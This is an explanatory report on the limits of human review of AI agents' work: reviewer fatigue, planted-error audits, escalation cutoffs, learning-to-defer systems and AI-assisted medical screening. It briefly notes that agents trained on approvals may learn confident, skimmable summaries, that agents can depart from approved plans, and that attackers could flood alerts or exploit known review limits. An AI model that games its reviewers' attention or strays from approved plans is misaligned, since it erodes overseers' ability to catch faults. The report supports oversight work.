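Logging ordinary work gives reviewers no extra task. Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, and for review times that don't rise as an agent's work becomes more complex. Either pattern could mean that the reviewer's attention is fading, but the paper offers both as ideas to develop, not as tested measures.

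Very short review times are the easiest to interpret. Someone who approves a 1,000-word report after 20 seconds would have had to read at 3,000 words per minute to finish it, more than 12 times the average adult speed, so they almost certainly did not read it all. A long review time is much weaker evidence of care, because the reviewer may have left the report open while doing something else.

Scrolling data, likewise, can show that a reviewer skipped lines but not that they read them. If a code change has 600 lines and the reviewer never scrolled past line 80, they did not read the rest in that window. If they reached the bottom, the log shows only that the lines appeared on the screen. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest recording whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, since a lack of questions may be a sign that they are no longer reviewing.

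To compare review times fairly, a team needs to know which items are difficult, and the length of the AI's reasoning may help identify them. Davidson (2025), in *AI Reasoning Effort Predicts Human Decision Time in Content Moderation*, found that people took longer over decisions on which AI models wrote more reasoning. Conklin and colleagues use this result to estimate how much time a reviewer will need for an item.

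Suppose a reviewer used to spend two minutes on items with 500 words of reasoning and five minutes on items with 3,000. If the reviewer now spends two minutes on both, they have probably stopped giving difficult items extra attention. The comparison would need a new baseline whenever the model changed, because models differ in how much they write.

Reasoning length would be least useful for faults the agent does not notice. An agent that overlooks a danger has no reason to write about it at length, so the item would look easy when a careful reviewer ought to slow down. Reasoning length may also be a weaker sign of difficulty in checking code or approving commands, which are different jobs from moderating content.

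Teams can also track how often reviewers disagree with an agent. A falling rate could mean that reviewers have become too compliant or that the agent has improved, and, as with approval rates, the log alone cannot show which. A drop in rejections from 10% of items to 4% is little cause for concern if the agent now makes errors in only 3% of them, but if it still makes errors in 8%, reviewers are missing at least half of those errors.

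Mitchell and colleagues also suggest checking whether the style of an agent's writing changes as its reviewers show signs of fatigue. Agents trained on people's approvals may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. No one appears to have tried this check on real overseers.

### Planted errors

An organisation can measure a reviewer's catch rate directly by planting items with a known fault in the normal queue and counting how many the reviewer stops. Heartbeats and review times show at best how hard the reviewer is trying. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted items "canaries" and suggest that a missed one could prompt a break, a change of task or retraining.

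The main difficulty is that a small number of planted items gives a very imprecise answer. If a reviewer catches 16 out of 20, the observed catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 58% to 92%. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives this range:

[ p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed catch rate, n is the number of planted items, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval narrows slowly as n grows.

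| Planted items | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% |

Detecting a change in a reviewer's catch rate takes even more planted items. To have an 80% chance of noticing a drop from 80% to 60%, an organisation needs about 80 planted items before the drop and 80 after it. If planted items make up 2% of the queue and the reviewer checks 100 items a day, getting through 80 of them takes 40 working days. Ten reviewers would get through 80 in four days, so an organisation can use planted errors to detect a problem with a team much sooner than a problem with one person.

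Splitting the results by type of fault makes the samples even smaller. With 20 planted items and five types, each reviewer gets four of each type, and someone who catches all four could still have a true catch rate of only 51%. The types matter, though, because people may catch one kind of fault reliably and miss another, as Dissanayake and colleagues found with silent defects in code. Planting only obvious errors would overstate how well a team catches faults.

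Planted items can also distort the work they measure. If one real item in 1,000 is bad and planted errors make up 2% of the queue, bad items become about 21 times as common. People usually find a larger share of targets when targets are common, so the measured detection rate may be higher than it would be without planted items. An organisation that plants errors permanently may benefit from some of this extra vigilance. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted items, especially if they are all written in the same style.

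The software has to prevent a planted command from running after a reviewer approves it, as in the experiment with 1,053 paid testers. It should also count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

### Estimating workload from a submarine's own data

An organisation may be able to predict workload without observing the reviewer. Conklin and colleagues propose doing this for a submarine's fire control technician, who runs the combat control system, tracks nearby vessels and plans the use of weapons. In their concept, the technician also watches for security alerts from a network of nearly a thousand nodes, and AI software investigates the alerts and writes out its reasoning for the technician to review.

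Many of these alerts come from faulty settings. The crew cannot fix some of them at sea, and some will never clear, so alarm fatigue is likely. Most systems choose what to show a person based on the software's estimate of how risky or uncertain the case is. Conklin and colleagues object that this treats a technician on a quiet passage the same as one evading a torpedo.

Their system would estimate the crew's workload from data the submarine already records. Workload counts as high when a weapon has power, when the boat is at periscope depth, when the crew is tracking more than 15 other vessels, or when the boat has manoeuvred at least three times in the past hour. It counts as low in training or when the boat is running deep. The system would also estimate exposure to attack, which rises when outside communications are active.

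For each alert, the software would then either handle it and log the decision, show the technician the riskiest step in the reasoning, ask for a full review, or send the case to specialists on shore if the boat can reach them. The threshold of seriousness at which low-value alerts reach the technician would rise with workload and fall with exposure. The technician would therefore see more alerts during a routine communications window and fewer during an evasion with no outside connection.

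Nobody has tested the idea. Conklin and colleagues present its central claim, that data about the vessel can predict a drop in review performance, as a hypothesis, and say that the thresholds need calibration. A test could plant faulty reasoning in the queue over many watches and compare how much of it reviewers catch at high and low estimated workload. If the vessel's data didn't improve on predictions made from the software's own confidence, the proposal would lose its main advantage.

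The system also carries a serious risk, because it would hide alerts at the busiest times, when an intrusion could do the most damage. Conklin and colleagues would keep every hidden alert for later inspection and regularly make the technician review a sample. They warn that an attacker could influence the number of alerts, yet they include that number in their estimate of the technician's capacity, so an attacker might flood the display to make the software hide more. The workload estimate applies to the whole room, so it would be the same for a rested technician and an exhausted one.

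The approach may be easier to try in an office. A company could estimate the workload of someone overseeing coding agents from the number of agents running, the prompts waiting and any service failure in progress. This would require no body sensors, and calibration errors would usually do less harm than on a submarine.

### Privacy and the effects of monitoring

Data about a vessel or a queue reveal little about any one person, but heart and brain recordings can reveal illness, and detailed logs can show what someone did minute by minute. Mitchell and colleagues call behavioural monitoring a form of workplace surveillance and warn that employers may reuse the data to evaluate performance. Alsanousi and Prabhu want employers to consider who owns the data and whether workers will agree to wear sensors for long periods.

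Monitoring can also change the behaviour it measures. Reviewers who know that their manager tracks review times can leave items open longer, and those who know about scroll logs can scroll to the bottom without reading. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Planted errors are harder to cheat on, as long as reviewers can't recognise them and the organisation also counts false alarms. If monitoring makes people anxious, their hearts beat faster and their pupils widen, and sensors may register these changes as extra workload.

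European law restricts some of this monitoring. Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's recitals say that emotions do not include physical states such as fatigue, so the ban probably covers a system that uses heart data to label a reviewer "frustrated" for a performance review, but not one that detects tiredness. The recitals don't specify whether mental workload counts as an emotion.

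The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also gives health data special protection, which may cover heart and brain recordings. Employers cannot easily rely on consent, because European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. The GDPR also requires organisations to collect only the data they need for a stated purpose. An employer that can measure oversight well enough by planting errors and counting how many employees catch would therefore find it hard to justify recording their brain activity as well.

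Employers can reduce the remaining risks by deleting raw recordings quickly, keeping the results out of performance reviews and telling reviewers what the system collects. They can also report results only for whole teams. For planted errors, this loses little useful information, because 20 items are too few to judge one reviewer, but 20 items for each of ten reviewers give a fairly precise figure for the team.

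## Choosing what a person reviews

A team that can't check everything its agents do has to choose what to review. Each escalation uses some of a reviewer's time and attention, leaving less for later cases. The software has to decide whether to escalate each case as it arrives, without knowing whether a worse one will follow. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats reviewer attention as a budget for these decisions, though its author has not measured how much attention the approach saves.

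### Setting a cutoff

Under the simplest rule, software gives each action a risk score and sends the action to a reviewer if the score is above a threshold. If the threshold is too low, reviewers waste time on false alarms, and if it is too high, more bad actions run without review.

The right cutoff depends on what the two mistakes cost. Suppose an action has a probability p of being bad and would cause a loss L if it were bad and ran. A review costs k in time and delay, and the reviewer stops a bad action with probability q. The review prevents an average loss of p × q × L, so it is worth doing if

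p > k / (q × L)

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats letting a seriously dangerous action run as 50 times as bad as escalating a harmless one. With that weighting, a perfect reviewer should review every action with more than a 2% chance of being dangerous. If the reviewer catches only half of the dangerous actions, the cutoff rises to 4%, because each review prevents less harm.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that a medical agent should escalate when its estimated chance of success falls below 90%, and an agent summarising content when it falls below 50%. If reviewers are perfect, these figures imply that preventing a medical failure is worth ten reviews and preventing a bad summary is worth two. Preventing a serious medical error is surely worth far more than ten. A hospital that valued it at 100 reviews would escalate below 99%, and would need enough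 people to handle the extra cases.

The formula works only if the scores are probabilities, meaning that about 5% of the actions with a score of 5% turn out to be bad. Many risk scores are only rankings. A team with such scores can still set a cutoff by replaying past actions whose outcomes it knows, adding up the losses from misses and false alarms at each possible cutoff, and choosing the cutoff with the lowest total.

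As with hospital alarms, even accurate software can flood reviewers with false alarms when most cases are harmless. If it wrongly flags 1% of the 6,000 actions that the 100 agents in the earlier example take each hour, checking the 60 false alarms takes three hours. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that overall accuracy is misleading here, since the software could still classify 99% of actions correctly.

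When the cutoff with the lowest total cost sends people more cases than they can handle, the team has to raise it until the cases fit. The team can then use the case just above the cutoff to estimate what more reviewer time would be worth. If reviewing that case prevents an average loss of 5 and costs 1, hiring another reviewer would probably be worthwhile. A cutoff that suits the average hour can still use up the day's reviews by noon if the morning is busy. Software could raise the cutoff as the remaining reviews run down, but a dangerous action would then be more likely to get through late in the day.

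Rules based on fixed counts have a similar problem. If software escalates every task to a person after 20 attempts, it interrupts a task that needs 50 and lets an agent stuck on a five-attempt task waste 15 more. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends relative limits, such as escalating when the work hasn't improved over the last fifth of the attempts allowed.

### What one more review is worth

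The formula assumes that an action runs unless a person stops it. Software can also block an action without asking anyone, and a review is then worth having only if it might reverse that decision. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) defines the value of a review as the average gain from changing what happens. A review that cannot change the decision therefore has no value, however much the reviewer knows.

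Suppose an action has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Running a dangerous action does 50 units of harm and blocking a harmless one does 1, so software should block any action with more than about a 2% chance of danger. It blocks this one, with an expected harm of 0.9 units. Suppose also that a reviewer's opinion would lower the estimate to 5% nine times out of ten and raise it to 55% otherwise. The opinion is informative, but both estimates are above 2%, so the software would block the action either way and the review would not reduce the expected harm.

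A better-informed reviewer might lower the estimate to 1% nine times out of ten and otherwise raise it to 91%. The action can run whenever the estimate falls to 1%, which reduces the average loss from 0.9 to about 0.46. The review is therefore worth about 0.44, minus the value of the reviewer's time.

Shah and colleagues studied 500 chest X-rays, using an AI model and five radiologists who looked for five conditions. When misses and false alarms were weighted equally, the images on which a radiologist improved the prediction most tended to be the ones where the opinion was most useful for the decision (an average correlation of 0.48). When a false alarm was weighted five times as heavily as a miss, the correlation disappeared. Among the tenth of cases where the radiologist and the model disagreed most, 97% of the opinions then had no estimated value, because the model's estimate was too far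 from the cutoff for one opinion to change the decision. Software that sent people the cases where they were most likely to disagree with the AI would then waste nearly all of those reviews.

The simple rule of reviewing the cases nearest the cutoff often works well enough. Shah and colleagues had software select from 5% to 50% of cases for review. Ranking cases by estimated value worked better than the simple rule only when many cases were close enough to the cutoff for a reviewer's opinion to matter. Otherwise, the two methods performed about equally well.

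The value of a review also depends on whether the reviewer can correct the error. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that a moderately risky answer with an easily corrected fault can deserve review before a riskier one that would need extensive reconstruction. For example, if answers have a 40% chance of being wrong and the reviewer catches 90% of the faults, 100 reviews stop 36 faults. If the chance is 60% but the reviewer catches only 20% of the faults, 100 reviews stop 12. The paper assigns each test case an ease of correction instead of measuring it with real reviewers, so a team would have to find out which faults its own reviewers can fix. The team should also rank cases by value per minute, since one long review may take as much time as ten short ones.

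### When escalating more catches less

So far, the catch rate q has stayed the same however many cases a reviewer sees. Turan built a simulation in which it falls as the reviewer sees more cases. The simulation uses 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them ambiguous or misleading. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. Fixed rules and an AI model scored each action from 0 to 100. The scores separated safe from dangerous actions so poorly that, with a reviewer who never tired, the policy with the lowest loss was to send the reviewer almost every action.

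The simulated reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, then gets worse by two percentage points with each further review. The catch rate is 80% at the 35th review and stays at 20% from the 65th on. The table shows the results for three capacities.

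| Reviews before fatigue begins | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, escalating everything lets through about 12 more of the 83 dangerous actions than the best policy does. However, the study simulated its reviewer using a formula that assumes the reviewer tires, and Turan acknowledges that the harm from too much escalation follows from that assumption. The simulation is a reason to look for this effect in real teams, but it doesn't show that the effect occurs there.

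The harm also depends on the order of the reviews. In the model, an extra review tires the reviewer for later reviews but doesn't affect earlier ones. If the reviewer could take the riskiest actions first, reviewing the others afterward would catch a few more dangerous actions without making the earlier reviews worse. The result therefore applies best to agents that pause for an answer whenever they reach a risky step, and less well to finished work that a reviewer can sort by risk.

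More reviewers would also help. Five fresh reviewers, each with a capacity of 25 actions, could check all 125 and, in the model, would miss nothing.

The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, which is below even the model's floor of 20%. Dangerous actions are also much rarer in ordinary work than in Turan's set, where they made up two-thirds of the actions. An organisation should therefore not adopt 64% as a target for escalation. If only one action in 100 were dangerous, escalating 64 of every 100 would produce at least 63 false alarms.

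Reasonable people may also disagree about which actions are dangerous. Turan asked an AI model to label the same 125 actions in the role of three reviewers. The cautious reviewer called 45 safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. The labels used to score the simulation were one person's judgement. A similar disagreement within a team would make any cutoff look too strict to some members and too loose to others.

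People who know a team's review limit can exploit it, so the limit is a security concern as well as a staffing one.

### Assigning cases to people with limits

Turan's model combines ideas from earlier research on "learning to defer", in which software learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person. The simplest approach gives the person any case where the AI is unsure. Later methods also estimate whether the person would do better, but most assume that the person has unlimited time and constant accuracy.

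*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes DeCCaF, a system that limits how many cases each person receives. Without limits, the best expert could end up with every case. The limits cover a period such as a day, because a reasonable monthly total can still include days with more cases than a person can handle. DeCCaF uses one model to estimate the right answer and another to predict how likely each expert is to get a particular case right. It can learn from ordinary work records because it needs only one expert's decision on each past case. An optimiser then assigns a whole batch of cases at once to get the best expected results within everyone's limits.

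The researchers tested DeCCaF on bank account applications, about 1% of them fraudulent, with simulated teams of nine fraud analysts. It reduced the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4%. Each analyst and the software received roughly a tenth of the cases, so the test measured the benefit of choosing the right reviewer for each case, not of choosing how many cases people review.

DeCCaF treats an analyst's last case of the day the same as the first. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, a system that models fatigue. The simulated person's performance improves during a short warm-up, peaks, and then declines along an S-shaped curve to a minimum. Each case sent to the person adds one to their workload, so the software learns to account for the effect of each review on later ones. It must also keep the share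 of cases the person decides within a set range.

FALCON's advantage grew with fatigue. In one set of image-recognition tests, accuracy was averaged over every division of labour, from all human to all AI. When the simulated person stayed accurate, FALCON scored 79.6% and the best rival 78.8%. When the person tired quickly, the scores were 72.4% and 67.4%. The software was trained and tested on the same pattern of fatigue in this comparison, but FALCON also came first when tested on a pattern it had not been trained on.

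These reviewers were also simulated. For one test, Zhang and colleagues took a curve from a study of people reading mammograms, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 films, and applied it to a simulated reader of colon slides. FALCON also assumes that every case is equally tiring and that nobody recovers during a session. It chooses only between the AI and the same tired person. An organisation has better options, since it can send a dangerous action to a colleague or make the agent wait until morning.

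### The cheapest policy that meets a target

An organisation that wants to deploy an agent needs to know how much review the results need to be reliable enough. READY, a framework from the AI company Scale AI, provides a test for this. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set a reliability target for the agent and its reviewers together. They use one set of cases to find the cheapest review policy that seems to meet the target, then freeze it and test it on new cases, because the policy that looks best on the first set may have done well partly by luck. The policy qualifies only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability, calculated from the new cases, reaches the target.

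The researchers applied READY to 16 AI systems and 750 cases in which an agent answers a question from a patient's records. One question is whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent stated how confident it was in its answer. The policy accepted answers at or above a confidence cutoff and sent the rest to a person, so overall reliability was

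R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the accuracy of those answers, and h is the reviewers' accuracy on the rest. The researchers assumed h was 90%.

Two of the systems had almost the same accuracy alone but needed very different amounts of review to meet a target of 76%. The accuracy of accepted answers in the table follows from the formula and the other figures.

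| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Share of cases sent to a person | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy of answers accepted without review | 78% | 84% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy that would still qualify | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The difference comes from how well each agent's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60%, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. Across all 16 systems, this ability was almost unrelated to accuracy, so an organisation that compares agents by accuracy alone could easily choose one that needs more review.

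People have to review fewer answers when an agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. To allow for luck, the researchers chose policies that reached at least 81% on the first set of cases, five points above the target. If an agent is right 72.5% of the time and its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, reviewers who are right 90% of the time would have to check about 49% of its answers to bring overall reliability to 81%. If low confidence picked out exactly the wrong answers, they would have to check only about 9%.

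Coarse confidence scores can make an agent much harder to supervise. Gemini-3.1-Pro's confidence scores took only five values, and no cutoff between them met the requirement, so its policy sent every case to a person. GLM-5.2's policy, by contrast, sent only 10.9% of cases to a person. Its estimated reliability was 76.2%, but it did not qualify because the lower confidence bound was 72.5%.

All these results depend on the assumption about reviewers, because nobody reviewed the escalated cases. The agent was least confident about these cases, and they may be harder than average for people too. Reviewers who check 39% of all cases may also be more tired than those who check 30%, but the study gives both groups the same accuracy. An organisation can avoid these problems by measuring its own reviewers' accuracy, which READY allows. At the least, it can check whether they do better than the lowest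 accuracy in the table. Reviewers who are right 75% of the time would be good enough for Sonnet 5's policy but not for GPT-5.4's.

A target of 76% is also low, since it allows almost one answer in four to be wrong. At a target of 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of cases. No policy could be more than 90% accurate, because that was the assumed accuracy of the reviewers. READY also counts all failures equally unless the organisation sets a separate limit on severe ones.

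### Simpler rules for everyday work

Many teams lack reliable risk scores and hundreds of cases with known answers, but they can still sort actions into tiers by how much harm an action could do and whether anyone can undo it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that software handle low-risk, reversible actions and that people review irreversible, unusual or high-impact actions and any aimed outside the organisation. Such a rule is easy to understand and audit. Actions that could cause a rare disaster also count as serious under it, even if their risk scores would indicate that the disaster is unlikely.

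Tiers have drawbacks, though. An action is reversible only if someone notices the problem in time, so deleting a file with a 30-day backup becomes permanent after 30 days. A series of steps that each look harmless can also do serious damage together. And tiers don't limit the total work. If 3% of 6,000 actions an hour fall in the top tier, people must review 180 cases an hour, and the team needs a narrower tier, more reviewers or fewer agents.

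Approving a plan instead of each step reduces the number of decisions much further. Reading a plan that covers 40 steps might take five minutes, while answering 40 separate prompts at 20 seconds each would take about 13. The reviewer also sees how the steps fit together. Agents sometimes depart from their plans, so this approach is safest when software can compare the agent's actions with the plan and escalate any that the plan doesn't cover. Irreversible steps may still be worth checking separately, because the agent may find information during the work that makes the original plan a bad idea.

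Batching means holding similar requests and answering them together, which reduces the effort of switching between agents. If recalling a project's background takes two minutes and each decision takes one, six questions about the project take 18 minutes to answer separately but about eight to answer together. However, agents have to wait longer. If a person reviews a batch every two hours, a question waits an hour on average. Batching therefore suits work that can wait and questions that share a background. An "approve all" button on a long list would save even more time, but would probably encourage people to approve requests without reading them.

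### Random samples

Tiers and cutoffs share a blind spot, since nobody sees the actions that the rule lets through. A team can check them by reviewing a random sample. If a share b of the items is bad and a reviewer catches each bad item with probability q, the chance that a sample of n catches at least one is

1 − (1 − bq)ⁿ

For example, if 2% of items are bad and the reviewer catches half of the bad items they see, each sampled item has a 1% chance of revealing a problem. A sample of 100 has a 63% chance of revealing at least one. The table shows how this chance changes with b and q.

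| Share of items that are bad | Catch rate | Chance that 100 items reveal a problem | Items needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | More than 99.9% | 32 |
| 2% | 90% | 84% | 165 |
| 2% | 50% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 5% | 5,990 |

Sampling therefore works well for finding common faults but poorly for rare ones. For rare faults, the number of items needed is about 3/(bq), so halving the catch rate doubles it. The formula assumes that each item is an independent draw. If one misconfigured agent produces all the bad items in one afternoon, a sample taken that morning will miss them.

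Reviewing a random sample of actions can reveal that an agent has a problem, but it doesn't stop bad actions outside the sample. It works best for reversible actions, where a team has time to find the cause and repair the damage. A random sample also gives a fair estimate of how often the escalation rule lets bad actions through. Escalated cases can't provide that estimate because the software chose them for looking risky. A team that reviews only escalated cases has no way to find out that its risk score has stopped working, so it makes sense to reserve some review time for random checks, even though most of them will find nothing.

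### How developers already ration attention

In practice, people who oversee agents make many of these choices without a formal rule. The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in 2025 used four shortcuts when they reviewed finished work:

- **Reading the plan instead of the work.** Developers assumed that the agent had done what its plan described. One had no interest in what happened in between.
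- **Relying on tests.** Developers looked at test results because these were easier to review than code. One argued that if people could guarantee that the tests captured every requirement, nobody would need to read the code at all.
- **Skimming.** Developers glanced over summaries, file lists or the names of functions. One asked the agent to draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change, then checked whether the main parts connected properly.
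- **Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas.** One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations to work that nobody can inspect in full, rather than laziness. Each habit saves a lot of time, but the developers tended to check the parts that were easiest to check, which may not be where faults are most likely or most harmful. Tests can't reveal a fault they don't cover, as the silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues showed. Skimming can reveal a missing file but is unlikely to reveal a wrong condition in the middle of a function.

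Trust in unfamiliar areas is the most worrying of the four, because developers check the work less when they are least able to recognise a mistake. It is better to send the work to someone who knows the language, although developers have some reason to check less, since a review by someone who can't recognise faults has little value. Agreement between two agents is weaker evidence than it seems, because agents that learned from similar data may make the same mistake.

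The interviews show that experienced developers use these shortcuts, but not how common the shortcuts are or how many faults they let through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The shortcuts probably become more tempting as agents take on longer tasks.

### Reviewer capacity thresholds

These rules determine which cases go to a person but don't limit how many that person receives. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department, recommends a maximum load per reviewer, set separately for each risk tier and period of time. Separate limits make sense because some cases take much more work than others. A reviewer might manage 100 routine approvals in a day but only ten changes to a payment system, so a single daily limit of 50 cases would be too low for the approvals and far too high for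 the payment system changes.

The institute doesn't suggest any numbers. Besides the warning signs already mentioned, such as a growing queue, it would track how long reviewers spend on each case, how often software escalates cases and how often reviewers overrule the agent. A team can also have people judge past cases with plenty of time, then see how many of the same faults reviewers catch at their normal workload. The difference is an estimate of how many faults reviewers miss because of their workload.

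When the load exceeds the limit, the institute would add reviewers or make agents wait. Raising the cutoff would also shorten the queue, but more actions would run without review. That is reasonable if those actions are easy to undo, but for irreversible ones waiting is usually safer, unless the delay itself does serious harm.

The institute also recommends reserving some decisions for people, even if an agent could handle them. This takes review time in the short run, but it helps reviewers keep the skills they need to judge an agent's work.

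## Whether AI-assisted review removes the limit or moves it

Even a team that chooses its cases well can have more to check than its reviewers can manage. It can then have AI do part of the checking, and three ways of dividing the work are common.

| Arrangement | Work that disappears | Work that appears |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides, and people see only exceptions | Routine approvals | Setting rules, handling the exceptions, checking a sample of what the AI allowed |
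| AI filters or ranks items, and people review them accordingly | Much of the reading of low-risk items | Testing the filter, dealing with a higher share of difficult items |
| AI explains or criticises, and a person decides every case | Some of the search for faults | Judging whether each explanation or criticism is right |

AI assistance relieves reviewers only if the new work takes less attention than the old work did.

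### Cervical screening and the break-even point

Cervical screening laboratories have used software to direct people's attention for more than 20 years, and American regulators have quantified the effort it saves. Without software, a screener, called a cytotechnologist, searches a whole smear slide under a microscope for abnormal cells. With it, the screener first looks at the areas the software has selected. If these look normal and the sample is adequate, the slide counts as negative. Otherwise, the screener reviews the whole slide by hand.

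Federal rules cap a screener's work at 100 slides in a day of at least eight hours, which allows 4.8 minutes per slide. Laboratories were inconsistent in counting slides that software had helped with, so in 2010 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a standard method. According to the FDA's *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload*, a slide counts as 0.5 if the screener looks only at the selected areas, 1 for a full manual review, and 1.5 for both. If a share f of the slides goes on to full review, the average load per slide is

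0.5 × (1 − f) + 1.5 × f = 0.5 + f

A slide reviewed entirely by hand counts as 1, so the software saves effort only if f is below one half.

| Share sent to full review | Average load per slide | Most slides per day under the cap of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 200 |
| 20% | 0.7 | 142 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 100 |
| 100% | 1.5 | 66 |

The same reasoning applies to any quick first look. If the first look takes t₁ minutes and a full review takes t₂, the average time per item is t₁ + f × t₂. This is less than t₂ if

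f < 1 − t₁/t₂

Suppose a code change takes ten minutes to review in full. If an overseer can check an AI summary of it in one minute, the summary saves time as long as fewer than 90% of changes still need a full review. If checking the summary takes six minutes, that share must be below 40%. This calculation counts only time, so it leaves out faults that the summary fails to mention.

The weights of 0.5 and 1.5 are approximations. The studies behind the devices' approval recorded hours worked and slides reviewed, but not the time spent on each slide (Gutierrez, 2016, *Cytology Workload Issues*). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later timed 102 cytotechnologists. The median time for a full manual review was close to the 4.8 minutes implied by the cap, but a rule based on the 75th percentile, which allows for slower reviews, might require a different cap. Gutierrez proposed that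 the software give each screener personal weights and update them from the screener's recent times. To stop very fast screeners from getting very high limits, the weights could stay within a range set by the timing study.

The FDA warns laboratories never to treat the cap as a target. The American Society of Cytopathology called the limits for software-assisted screening "extremely high", according to CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists. The society recommended that a laboratory's screeners average no more than 70 counted slides a day and screen for no more than seven hours a day. That allows six minutes per counted slide, a quarter more than the federal cap allows.

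The society also found that screeners tend to send fewer slides to full review as their workload rises, and then detect fewer abnormalities. This problem doesn't show up in the workload count. If a hurried screener cuts full reviews from 20% of slides to 5%, the average load per slide falls from 0.7 to 0.55, and the cap then allows 181 slides a day instead of 142. The society therefore recommended full review of at least 15% of slides, or twice the rate of abnormal results if that is higher. A team that uses AI summaries could set a similar minimum, so that reviewers cannot make room for more work by opening fewer items.

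New York has a stricter limit of 80 cervical slides a day, which a laboratory director can raise to 96 for an experienced and accurate screener. In August 2026 the state proposed raising the standard limit to the federal 100 and abolishing the exception. The draft, New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026), adjusts the limit for the hours a screener spends examining slides, so someone who screens for seven hours could examine 87 slides instead of the current 70. The American Society of Cytopathology also recommends 70, but as a laboratory average. The state took comments until 4 September, according to the Wadsworth Center's *Laboratory Standards*.

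### Relief in breast screening

The strongest evidence that AI can relieve reviewers comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening or screening with AI. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the roughly 7% that scored 10, and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to read the image before turning the marks on.

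*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers detected. The final results, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026), added interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear result and the next scheduled screening.

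| | With AI | Ordinary screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Meetings of two radiologists to settle difficult cases | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

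With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found a larger share of the cancers. The researchers wanted to show that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher), so the trial met its goal but did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

The extra work was small, with 65 more meetings and 83 more recalls, and 76 of those recalls corresponded to extra cancers found. But the trial measured the number of readings, not the time they took. Radiologists may have spent longer on each reading when they had marks to consider, although the average reading would have had to take about 80% longer to cancel the saving.

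The saving came almost entirely from removing the second reader. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so this method could remove at most about half of the readings. An organisation where one person reviews each item could save as much only by letting some items through unread.

MASAI used one AI system in one country, with 16 mostly experienced radiologists. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how often screening found cancers that would never have caused harm. It is still much better evidence than most studies of human oversight offer, because it randomly assigned real patients and followed them for two years. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have started using AI in screening.

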